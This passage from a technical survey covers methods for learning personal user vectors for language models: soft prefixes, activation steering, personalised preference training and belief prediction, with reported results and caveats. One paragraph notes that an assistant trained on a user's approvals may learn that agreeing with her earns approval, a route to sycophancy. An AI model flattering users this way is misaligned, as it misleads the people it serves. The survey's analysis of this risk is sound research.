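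The conditioned model answered eight neutral questions about everyday situations and twelve interview questions designed to bring out a trait without naming it, such as how the person behaves on arriving at a party where they know only one guest. A separate scorer, trained only on real people's posts, then predicted each person's personality from the model's answers. If a prediction matches the person's actual label, the vector has carried information about that person into the text.

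The comparison included two other methods that make a vector. PPlug weights a person's posts according to the question. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes DEP, which represents people by how they differ from others. Three more methods used ordinary text. The table gives the results for the interview questions.

| What the model received | MBTI (AUC) | Essays (AUC) | PANDORA (correlation) |
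|---|---|---|---|
| Refined vector | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
| Encoder's vector | 0.729 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| PPlug vector | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.208 |
| DEP vector | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.156 |
| Five of the person's posts | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.104 |
| Predicted traits, in words | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.079 |
| Summary of the person's posts | 0.578 | 0.532 | 0.118 |
| Another person's vector | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
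| No vector | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |

On MBTI, the refined vector clearly scores best, but its advantage disappears when the model receives another person's vector. The gain therefore comes from using the right person's vector, not just from adding a prefix. With no vector, the answers don't depend on the person, so the 0.556 in the last row indicates roughly how much chance alone can move these scores.

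Much of the lead comes from refinement, a step the other methods don't have. On the neutral questions, the encoder's vector scored 0.649, slightly below PPlug's 0.661, and the refined vector scored 0.754.

A method could also score well by copying a person's style, since both the encoder and the scorer relied on LUAR. Cho and Cheong therefore repeated the scoring with two text embeddings unrelated to authorship. The refined vector still came first, scoring 0.686 and 0.790 on the interview questions. With the less favourable embedding, its lead over DEP on those questions was small enough to be due to chance.

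No method leads consistently on the Big Five personality traits, and all the scores are low. If these traits are hard to infer even from the people's real writing, no way of conditioning the model could do well on this test.

### What the MBTI result may be measuring

The forum may have inflated the MBTI result. Its members display their type beside their posts, and some probably discuss it too. A scorer trained on those posts could learn that people who write about being an INFP, one of the 16 types, tend to be INFPs. A vector trained to predict the same posts could lead the model to mention the person's type in its answers. The score would then partly measure how well the model repeats a person's description of themselves.

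Cho and Cheong mention no step that removed type names from the posts, so the scorers may be responding to those names. Swapping in another person's vector can't rule this out, because each vector would reflect its owner's talk about types. The other text embeddings can't either, because they would also pick up the words. Cho and Cheong accept that the scorers may partly respond to topic or vocabulary.

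However, talk about types can't easily explain the whole lead. The model that received five of the person's posts also received any such talk in them, but scored only 0.656. The MBTI collection is also about four times the size of Essays and seven times the size of PANDORA, so there was more data for training both the vectors and the scorers. Repeating the experiment with the type names removed would show how much of the 0.782 remains.

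The vectors contain some information about personality. A simple classifier could predict each MBTI axis from the vectors of new people, with AUCs from 0.644 to 0.741. But none of the ten directions in which the vectors vary most correlated significantly with any axis, so most of the variation must reflect other things, such as subject matter and style. A vector learned from Ruth's posts might likewise mix her views on the railways with her punctuation and her interest in buses.

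### Moving a vector to another model

A soft prefix trained directly for one language model is of little use to another, because each model has its own embeddings. Cho and Cheong's system stores the 128 numbers separately from the prefix, so a second model needs only a new adapter to turn them into a prefix.

They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from a different family. They kept the vectors and encoder fixed and trained only the new adapter, with the reconstruction and margin terms. On the 120 MBTI users, the AUC was 0.592 with the right person's vector, 0.492 with another person's and 0.451 with none. The right vector's advantage over another person's was 0.100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.198. So some of the effect carries over to the new model, but its size is very uncertain. On the introvert-extravert axis, another person's vector scored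 higher than the right one.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Don't Start Over*, for companies that replace their language model and don't want to retrain every user's vector. Their adapter converts a soft prefix made for the old model into one for the new model. To save time, they trained it on a small sample of users. To choose the sample, they grouped users with similar vectors, divided each group by how much its members' past ratings varied, and drew users from these subgroups.

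Researchers used an adapter to move the vectors of 30,287 users, based on Amazon film and television ratings, from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 3 billion. Training the adapter on 2,000 users took about half an hour, compared with 24 hours to retrain the vectors for all users. The typical error was 0.932 stars after the move and 0.941 after full retraining. The vectors also still worked after being moved through five models in sequence.

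Zhao and colleagues suggest that moved vectors can beat retrained ones because a shared adapter learns a more general pattern than thousands of vectors trained separately. But the adapter has 88 million weights, so it may also have learned which products people like in general. Testing it with other people's vectors, as Cho and Cheong did, would distinguish between the two explanations. These experiments tested predictions of ratings and clicks, so they don't show how well a moved vector preserves a person's writing style.

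### Other ways in

Researchers have tried taking the user vector's numbers from several other sources and feeding them into the model at several other points. The table compares six designs, including Cho and Cheong's. TAP-PER, LatentPersonal and the steering weights come from work described below.

| Design | Where the numbers come from | Where they enter | Stored for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
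| Personality Latents | Free vector, or encoder plus refinement | Soft prefix | 128 numbers |
| DEP | Embeddings of past reviews, compared with other people's | Soft prompts beside the review text | Past reviews or their embeddings; no total given |
| Latent Personal Memory | Free slots trained on chat history | Soft prefix that changes with the question | About 65,000 numbers |
| TAP-PER | Free prefix, plus a summary of past records | Soft prefix, with changes to the model's weights | About 32,000 numbers, plus 4,096 per past record |
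| LatentPersonal | Encoder that reads a few examples | The model's weights | 16 numbers |
| Steering weights | Calculated from ratings of replies | The model's internal activations | 4 numbers |

DEP writes product reviews. Suppose Ruth has reviewed a history of the railways. A frozen network turns her review into an embedding e, and does the same for m other people's reviews of the book, giving e₁ to eₘ. The system then calculates

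d = e − (e₁ + … + eₘ) / m

All the reviews discuss the same book, so the subtraction should remove much of what they share and leave what is distinctive about Ruth's. A sparse autoencoder filters both e and d. It is a network that compresses a list while keeping most of the compressed numbers near zero. The results enter a frozen model as soft prompts, alongside the text of her earlier review.

Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the generated reviews matched the real ones with METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 based on matching words. On books, DEP scored 0.316, and the best text-only method using the same model scored 0.246. Removing the difference vector lowered DEP's score only to 0.311, while removing the text of the earlier review lowered it to 0.223. This also affects Cho and Cheong's comparison, where DEP apparently relied on its vector alone.

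In Latent Personal Memory, the question determines which of a person's slots contribute to the prefix, so Ruth's prefix for a question about holidays can differ from her prefix for one about politics. To train the slots, Das and colleagues cut a person's chat history into chunks and had the model predict each chunk with a prefix chosen using the previous chunk. If they had chosen the prefix using the chunk being predicted, it would have revealed information about the text the model had to predict.

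This design can also fail if attention concentrates on a few slots and leaves the rest unused. An extra term in the loss penalises attention that becomes too concentrated. When Das and colleagues removed this term, accuracy on questions about long conversations fell from 33.3 to 30.3 percent.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, split the person into two parts in their system, TAP-PER. A free prefix of eight vectors, about 32,000 numbers in all, holds lasting preferences. A second prefix summarises past records, such as films the person has tagged, and gives more weight to those that resemble the current question. It also discounts older records:

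adjusted score = relevance − λₜ log(1 + time gap) − λₒ log(1 + number of records since)

Training sets the two λ values, which control how quickly old records lose influence. The system adds the two prefixes together and places the result before the question.

TAP-PER also changes the language model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small learned correction, shared by all users, to each weight matrix. TAP-PER beat the methods Cao and colleagues compared it with on all six tasks of LaMP, a personalisation benchmark that includes tagging films and writing headlines. On film tagging, accuracy was 59.5 percent with no personal information, 65.7 percent with the record prefix and 75.1 percent with both prefixes. Removing the shared corrections lowered accuracy with both prefixes to 70.2 percent, so the prefixes work better when the model can adapt to them.

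Cao and colleagues emphasise that the free prefix is 130 times smaller than a separate LoRA correction for each user. But if a person has 500 saved records, the records take up about 4 megabytes, roughly 60 times as much space as the prefix.

LatentPersonal, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, has no prefix in its main version. It uses a person's numbers to change the LoRA correction itself. The correction to a grid of weights is a sum of 16 patterns, and each person has 16 numbers that set the strength of each pattern:

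ΔW = z₁P₁ + z₂P₂ + … + z₁₆P₁₆

The patterns are the same for everyone. If Ruth's third number is 0, the third pattern has no effect on her replies, and if it is negative, the pattern works in reverse. Every layer that has a correction uses the same 16 numbers.

An encoder calculates the numbers in a person's vector from as little as one example of a question and the answer the person wanted. During training, Chen and colleagues measured the loss on other examples from the same person, which discourages the encoder from just storing details of the examples it has read. A penalty also keeps each person's numbers close to a standard random distribution unless the examples justify moving away from it.

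On HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with a personal assistant, another language model rated from 1 to 10 how well the content suited the user. With one example, LatentPersonal scored 5.95, or 4.57 without the further penalty. The next best method scored 5.64, with an overlapping error range, and the unmodified model scored 3.57. With eight examples, a LoRA correction trained for each user scored 6.26 and LatentPersonal scored 6.24. LatentPersonal's advantage is greatest when it has the least information about the person. Adapting to someone from one example took it about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for training a separate correction.

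Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. It doesn't change the prompt or the weights. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied this method to toxicity in replies, using PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language models' answers.

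Diaconescu found a direction for each of four properties: toxicity, attacks on identity, profanity and threats. Each direction is the average difference in activations between replies that people preferred and replies they rejected, taken from pairs that differed in that property. A person's four weights, w₁ to w₄, then combine the directions v₁ to v₄:

new activations = activations + α(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄)

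The number α sets the overall strength. In one version, each property's weight reflected how much of it appeared in the replies a person had rated poorly.

The test measured how often steering raised the probability of a person's preferred reply more than that of the reply they rejected. Steering with personal weights did this for 59.9 percent of 197 records, and steering with one direction shared by everyone did it for 54.3 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be luck. The 59.9 percent was also the best result among several steering strengths. In a separate test of how closely the toxicity of replies matched people's preferences, only the shared direction gave a statistically significant improvement after Diaconescu corrected for the number of comparisons.

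Steering can also damage the writing. When Diaconescu applied the shared direction too strongly, the model's replies became repetitive loops and their perplexity rose from 7.7 to 48,581.

The main results of these systems come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The sizes in the table also don't measure how much information each system captures about a person. LatentPersonal's 16 numbers can have a large effect because they select from patterns already learned from many users, while the slots in Latent Personal Memory have to hold a chat history that the model can't otherwise access.

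### Author vectors from the start

All six designs add something to a model that can already write. Some people working on AI safety have instead discussed building author vectors into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The model would learn a vector for each document's author, and other vectors for details such as its date. Author labels would help to train the author vectors where they are available, and the model would otherwise infer a vector from the text.

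Users could then set the author vector directly instead of describing an author in a prompt. They could blend two authors' vectors, or look for directions in the vector space that correspond to meaningful differences between people. The proposal also includes vectors for truthful and for helpful writing, and the standards for each could differ between users.

One version would require every document by the same author to have the same vector. But people write differently in different places. A researcher's journal articles, blog posts and tweets may have little in common, and an author vector arguably ought to capture that. The date and place of writing could account for some of the variation. Alternatively, each person could have a general vector, which the model would combine with the date to produce a more specific one. A user could then also ask how an author might have written at a time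 from which none of their writing survives.

The objection also applies to existing systems. Cho and Cheong drew each person's writing from a single collection, so their test can't show whether a vector learned from Ruth's forum posts would suit her letters to the council. Latent Personal Memory and TAP-PER partly address this problem by making the prefix depend on the question.

This is still a proposal, with no specific architecture or experiment behind it. Parts of it exist on a smaller scale. The Twitter model that Li and colleagues built in 2016 learned its speaker vectors together with the network that wrote the replies. Chen and colleagues blended the vectors of two users, and the model's replies gradually became better suited to one and less suited to the other.

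In *SociaLLM*, Leventov proposed a model that would keep a running state for each person instead of a fixed vector. It would train on chats and forums with stable user identities and timestamped messages. It builds on Mamba, a type of language model that carries a compact summary forward and updates it with each new piece of text. SociaLLM would track the current conversation, the user's history of writing and reading, and the history of the person they are talking to. Ruth's state would change whenever she wrote or read something, without retraining a vector.

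The parts that track the user and the other person would share weights, which Leventov hoped would lead the model to represent both in similar ways. One planned use was to predict which comments a reader would find new or insightful and move them up the page, to counter online echo chambers. Leventov estimated that training would cost twice as much as for an ordinary language model on one-to-one conversations, and 10 to 15 times as much on busy forums.

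When Leventov published the proposal, nobody had trained SociaLLM or designed it in detail. Leventov was looking for a partner to help apply for a grant of up to $100,000. A commenter roughly estimated that the model would cost between $3.3 million and $33 million.

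## Learning a user vector from which answers a person prefers

Ruth may never fill in a survey or post on a forum, but an assistant can show her two answers and ask which she prefers. Developers already train assistants on choices like these. If they also record who made each choice, they can learn a vector for each person.

### What a shared reward does with disagreement

In ordinary preference training, people compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. A reward model gives each answer a score, r(x, y), for how much people are likely to prefer it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

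P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

σ is the sigmoid again, so equal scores give 0.5 and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. A second stage trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

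The formula gives an answer the same score no matter who reads it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proved that this amounts to a majority vote. When several people compare the same two answers, the best-fitting reward model predicts that each person will choose an answer with probability equal to the share of the group that chose it. A language model trained to earn high scores then favours the more popular answer for everyone.

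Gârbacea gives the example of a group in which 60 percent prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats. If everyone always picks the kind they prefer, the reward model predicts a 0.6 chance of choosing the direct answer, when the true chance is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The prediction is off by 0.4 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority. If the split is 90 to 10, it is off by 0.1 and 0.9. Li and colleagues show that the minority is always further from the prediction, and that its distance grows with the size of the majority.

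A choice between two answers also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one, so a mild preference in the larger group can outweigh a strong one in the smaller group. Ruth could be in the minority on formality, length and directness at once, and the model would then suit her badly in all three ways.

### A shared part and a personal offset

P-RLHF, the system that Li and colleagues built, gives person i the vector

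eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

Each user vector combines a shared part, e₀, which should capture common preferences, such as for accurate answers, with an offset, oᵢ, specific to each person. The combined vector enters the language model as a soft prefix, alongside anything the person has written about themselves. In a version meant for large numbers of users, each person's vector is instead a weighted mix of 10 or 100 shared vectors.

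To train all this, Li and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as the score. Let h(y) be the log-probability of an answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original model, so that h(y) is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO raises h for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The personalised version, P-DPO, minimises

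−α log σ(β[hᵢ(y₁) − hᵢ(y₂)]) − (1 − α) log σ(β[h₀(y₁) − h₀(y₂)])

Here y₁ is the answer the person preferred. The software calculates hᵢ with the person's own vector and h₀ with the shared part alone. β controls how close the model stays to the original, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Each comparison therefore counts twice. When Ruth prefers a blunt answer, the first term makes blunt answers more likely with her prefix, and the second shifts the shared part slightly towards blunt answers too. Joint training adjusts the shared part, the offsets and the language model.

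An unknown user gets e₀ with no offset, so the answers reflect what most training users preferred, much as in ordinary training. If the user has written a description, the model uses that too. Keeping the offset separate would also let a developer limit its size.

### Testing P-RLHF

In the simplest test, Li and colleagues took ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. With e₀ alone, it wrote long summaries, as ordinary DPO did. The vectors clearly separated people who disagreed. No summary in the training data was empty, but an empty summary earns the highest possible score from someone who always prefers the shorter text. A model can therefore learn a preference correctly from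 comparisons and still give an answer no real reader would want.

The next test used six artificial users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. GPT-4 chose answers on their behalf and later judged the results. It rated P-DPO's answers better than ordinary DPO's in 90.9 percent of comparisons on average, but in only 63.0 percent for one user. P-DPO, which never saw a description of any user's tastes, also won 70.2 percent of comparisons with a model that had those descriptions in its prompt.

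Li and colleagues also tested P-DPO on real preferences, using PRISM, which contains the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received what these people had written about themselves. GPT-4o then played the user and judged 76 samples from 20 people. The table gives P-DPO's win rate, the percentage of samples in which GPT-4o preferred its answer.

| Version of P-DPO | Against ordinary DPO | Against the answer the person had chosen |
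|---|---|---|
| Personal offsets | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Mix of 10 shared vectors | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Mix of 100 shared vectors | 65.8 | 60.5 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so P-DPO could score above 50 percent without winning more often than it lost. Ten of the 20 people were not in the training data and had no vector of their own, so personal vectors can't explain any wins on their samples. A version that used comparisons but no written descriptions had a win rate of 51.3 percent on the same 20 people and 65.4 percent on a sample of 70, which suggests that the result depends a lot on who is in the sample. Real people supplied the training data, but none of them judged the new answers.

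### Rewards as weighted sums

P-RLHF needs further training before it can learn an offset for someone new. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce the work by personalising only the reward. They score an answer on several base rewards, φ₁ to φⱼ, which are the same for everyone, and each person's vector contains the weights:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wⱼφⱼ(x, y)

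*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes this arrangement, shared features with separate weights for each user, as the standard one in research on personalisation.

Suppose the first base reward rises with detail and the second with informality. Answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B on detail and 1.0 higher on informality. Ruth likes detail but not informality, so her weights are (1.2, −0.5). Colin's weights are (−0.3, 0.9).

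- Ruth: 1.2 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 1.0 = 0.10, and σ(0.10) = 0.525
- Colin: (−0.3) × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.75, and σ(0.75) = 0.679

Ruth has a 52.5 percent chance of preferring A, because its tone almost cancels out the detail she likes. Colin's chance is 67.9 percent.

Training fits the base rewards and everyone's weights together, using a form of matrix factorisation in which pairs of answers take the place of survey questions. The base rewards have no names, but when Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each, it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The numbers also have no fixed scale, since doubling every base reward and halving every weight would leave all the predictions unchanged. Using more than about six base rewards brought little improvement.

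The method requires many people to judge the same pairs of answers, but PRISM's participants mostly saw different pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate more users, which gave them 50 judgements for each prompt.

### Choosing questions for a new user

For a newcomer, the base rewards stay fixed and the software estimates only a handful of weights. It can do this quickly if it asks about the right pairs. Let d be the list of differences between two answers on the base rewards, and p the predicted chance of preferring the first. The software summarises what it has learned so far in a matrix:

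H = cI + the sum of p(1 − p)ddᵀ over past comparisons

I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. The next pair should have the largest dᵀH⁻¹d, which is where the prediction is most uncertain. Suppose c is 1 and Ruth has already judged four pairs that differed only in detail, each with d = (1, 0) and p = 0.5. Each comparison added 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, so that entry is now 2 and the second is still 1. Another pair like these would score 1/2, and a pair that differs only in informality would score 1, so the software next shows Ruth a pair that differs in informality. It can use a language model to write the two answers.

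When the questions were chosen this way, 15 comparisons worked as well as more than 40 with random questions. In a test with artificial users, the personalised answers beat the original model's 77 percent of the time after 5 comparisons, 83 percent after 10 and 85 percent after 20.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). Their choices are better evidence than verdicts from GPT-4o playing a role. However, the volunteers never compared answers adapted to them with answers adapted to someone else, so part of the gain could come from changes most people would have liked.

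### Reading the vector off a few choices

Another approach uses an encoder. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, the encoder reads a few of a person's comparisons and returns a range of plausible vectors, described by a mean and a variance for each number. The reward model scores an answer using a vector z drawn from that range. Training minimises

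−log P(the person's choice, given z) + β × KL

The KL term measures how far the range is from a standard bell curve, and works like the penalty in LatentPersonal.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on artificial users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, using only pairs on which the two types disagreed. With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8 percent of choices, while a single reward model shared by all users predicted 49.8 percent, no better than chance. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5 and 53.5 percent. VPL can also use the variance to choose the most informative questions, which halved the number needed in simulated robot tasks.

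The encoder can also fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that VPL's encoder sometimes produced the same vector for everyone. VPL's KL term contributes to this problem because it is smallest when the vector contains no information about the user. Cho and Cheong's margin term guards against a similar problem.

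Kim and Kim's remedy is to invent an opposite for each user, someone who made the reverse choice every time. If the encoder uses the choices, the two should get different vectors, so an extra loss term pushes their means towards mirror images of each other. On their test with four types of user, VPL collapsed at every setting they tried and scored 57.1 percent with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, about the same as a shared reward. The new method scored 62.2 percent.

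Other successors kept the weighted sums. *LoRe* (2025) learns the base rewards and the weights together, then fits only the weights for a new user. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a large pool of answers that nobody has compared. Using this pool is difficult because comparisons determine only the difference between two scores. A reward model could give one pair 101 and 100 and another pair 1 and 0. It would rank both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer from the first would score far higher than the preferred answer from the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls each pair's average towards zero, ideally giving 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases. It can then guess which answers in the pool a user would like, and train on the guesses it is confident about.

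Xu and colleagues tested the methods on real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and between chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly for people in the training data, with about 20 people in each test. MRM trains a shared starting point that can adapt to each user in a few steps.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not personalised | 64.5 | 80.3 |
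| Shared reward trained on the same choices | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| VPL | 57.0 | 64.9 |
| LoRe | 65.3 | 81.3 |
| MRM | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| PerSPL | 70.7 | 83.0 |

VPL ran on GPT-2, a much weaker language model than the other methods used, so its low scores are weak evidence about the method. PerSPL beat the best alternative by 0.7 points on summaries and 1.7 on chatbot answers, far less than the gains on artificial users designed to have conflicting tastes.

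### Is there anything personal to learn?

When a personalised model improves on a shared reward, the improvement may not come from the personal part of the model. To separate the personal part's contribution from the rest, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, as P-RLHF does with its vectors. The paper uses PRISM and Community Alignment, another large collection of people's choices between answers.

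On Community Alignment, their model was 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting choices than an existing reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, even for people with more than 200 comparisons each. For new users, learning a deviation from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the population part alone, and using up to 50 comparisons brought no gain. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than someone else's did.

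The method finds personal preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker than the planted ones, or could take a form that weighted sums over one reward model's internal numbers can't represent. The choice of answer pairs may also matter, because if one answer is better than the other, most people will choose it whatever their tastes.

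Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in LoRe's published code. The code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation. With the error corrected, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, level with a reward model without personalisation.

People's choices between answers also shift over time, much like the survey answers Converse studied. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a small sample of ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

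Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on Converse to argue that some recorded choices express no preference, and that people make up others on the spot from whatever catches their attention. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They think clear differences in quality probably do produce stable choices. It is more doubtful that questions about values do, and a personal vector would be most useful for those questions.

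### Approval is not belief

Even if Ruth chooses consistently, her choices show only which answers she approves of. She might pick an answer about immigration because it is short, explains a term she didn't know or admits uncertainty. Gârbacea lists values, expertise, the task, urgency and culture among the influences on such choices. A vector trained on Ruth's choices mixes all of these, and an assistant that follows it may learn that agreeing with her earns her approval, which is one way assistants become sycophantic.

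Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured approval and belief separately in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on divisive issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers from AI models. On all 20 issues, at least one answer received high approval from both sides. Approval of answers with a short paragraph for each side was, on average, less than 10 percent lower than approval of answers written from the participant's own side. The two sides' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5 percent on average.

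So if Ruth approves of a balanced answer about immigration, we learn almost nothing about her own view. Her choice between an answer that argues for more immigration and one that argues for less would reveal more, since people did rate their own side's answers somewhat higher. How much a preference vector reflects her beliefs therefore depends on which pairs she has seen. We can't measure this with the data behind the experiments in this section because, as Stray and colleagues point out, PRISM doesn't record its participants' positions on issues and Community Alignment contains no political prompts.

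## How well the vectors capture what people believe

A good overall score is not enough to show that Ruth's vector captures her beliefs. The vector should also pass five tests:

- It should predict her answers better than a stranger's vector does. Otherwise the model is using knowledge about people in general.
- It should predict them better than her age, sex, income and similar facts do. Otherwise it has only learned how people like her tend to answer.
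- It should predict her opinions on subjects she has not yet given a view on.
- It should stay accurate when her opinions change.
- If it comes from her writing, it should reflect her views as well as her style.

Kim and Lee's vectors and Cho and Cheong's vectors for personality types pass the comparison with strangers, but the weights that Eldagla and colleagues learned from people's choices in PRISM fail it. Direct answers to opinion questions seem to identify a person's views much better than choices between replies do.

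### Demographics or earlier opinions

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared how useful people's demographics and earlier opinions are for predicting their beliefs. Nine openly available language models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, predicted whether each of 5,775 users of the debating website Debate.org agreed with a proposition such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The prompt contained the user's demographic profile, their earlier stances (16 on average), both or neither. The models had no further training, so the experiment tests how useful this information is, not how well a vector captures it.

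The table gives the average macro F1 score, which is high only when a model correctly identifies both the people who agree and the people who disagree. Guessing at random scores about 50, and always choosing the more common answer scores lower.

| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
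| Economics | 49.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 58.2 |
| Science | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Games | 45.7 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| All 23 subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

In sports and games, demographics helped very little, while earlier stances added about six points. In religion and politics, demographics did slightly better than earlier stances, and Malone and colleagues conclude that these beliefs are more closely tied to social identity.

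However, the demographic profile included the user's own statement of their political ideology and religion. Telling a model that someone is agnostic gives it one of their beliefs, so it hardly needs their age or income to predict whether they think there is a god. The comparison therefore probably makes demographics look more predictive than they would if they included only facts such as age, sex and education.

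All the scores are low. The best single model, Phi-4, reached 63.5 with both kinds of information, and a majority vote of the nine models reached 61.7 overall and 72.1 on religion. Larger models might do better. Malone and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so we don't know how well a person would do with the same information.

### From one opinion to another

Earlier opinions help most when they are on a related subject. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Factor analysis sorted the statements into nine clusters, and ratings within each cluster tended to rise and fall together. One cluster was about ghosts and other supernatural matters, and another about issues that divide the American parties. Chuang and colleagues call this structure a belief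 network.

They then asked language models to play each respondent. Some prompts included the respondent's rating of one statement, the most representative of its cluster. The table shows the average distance between the model's ratings and the respondent's real ones, both on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
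| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| The same, plus an opinion from another cluster | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| The same, plus an opinion from the same cluster | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

An unrelated opinion made almost no difference to three of the models and made Llama worse. A related opinion improved all four, though by very different amounts. GPT-3.5's error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 on supernatural beliefs, but only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan issues.

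The statements were claims of fact, and chatbots tend to give the accepted answer even when playing someone who would reject it. Mentioning a belief in ghosts in the prompt may counter this tendency, so part of the gain may have little to do with links between beliefs. The experiment also used the most informative statement in each cluster, which an assistant talking to Ruth would be unlikely to come across.

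In *PRIMEX*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) tested whether richer information carries over to new subjects. They asked 858 US residents 30 opinion questions from surveys on food and medicine, economic inequality, and the state of America in 2050. Respondents explained nine of their answers in their own words. They also answered 18 worldview questions, which measure how far a person sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive (meaning it has purposes and interacts with us).

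In one test, GPT-4o received nine of a person's opinions, three from each survey, and predicted the other 21. In a harder test, it received ten opinions about food and medicine and predicted 20 on the other two subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers it predicted correctly for 428 people.

| Information in the prompt | Familiar subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 42.4 | 39.2 |
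| Demographics and opinions | 45.2 | 39.8 |
| The same, plus worldview | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus explanations instead of worldview | 48.1 | 40.2 |
| All of these | 48.3 | 40.7 |

The extra information improved on demographics alone by about six points on familiar subjects and 1.4 points on new ones. So knowing Ruth's opinions on animal testing, and her reasons for them, would barely help GPT-4o predict her view of inequality.

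Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also measured how much each explanation raised the probability the model gave to the person's other answers. The average effect was small, and some explanations made the predictions worse. The most useful explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful and closer in wording to the questions whose answers the model had to predict. The least useful explanations contained more signs of the person's worldview, as identified by GPT-4o. The explanations therefore seem to help mainly by covering the same topics as the test questions, and much less by revealing a general outlook.

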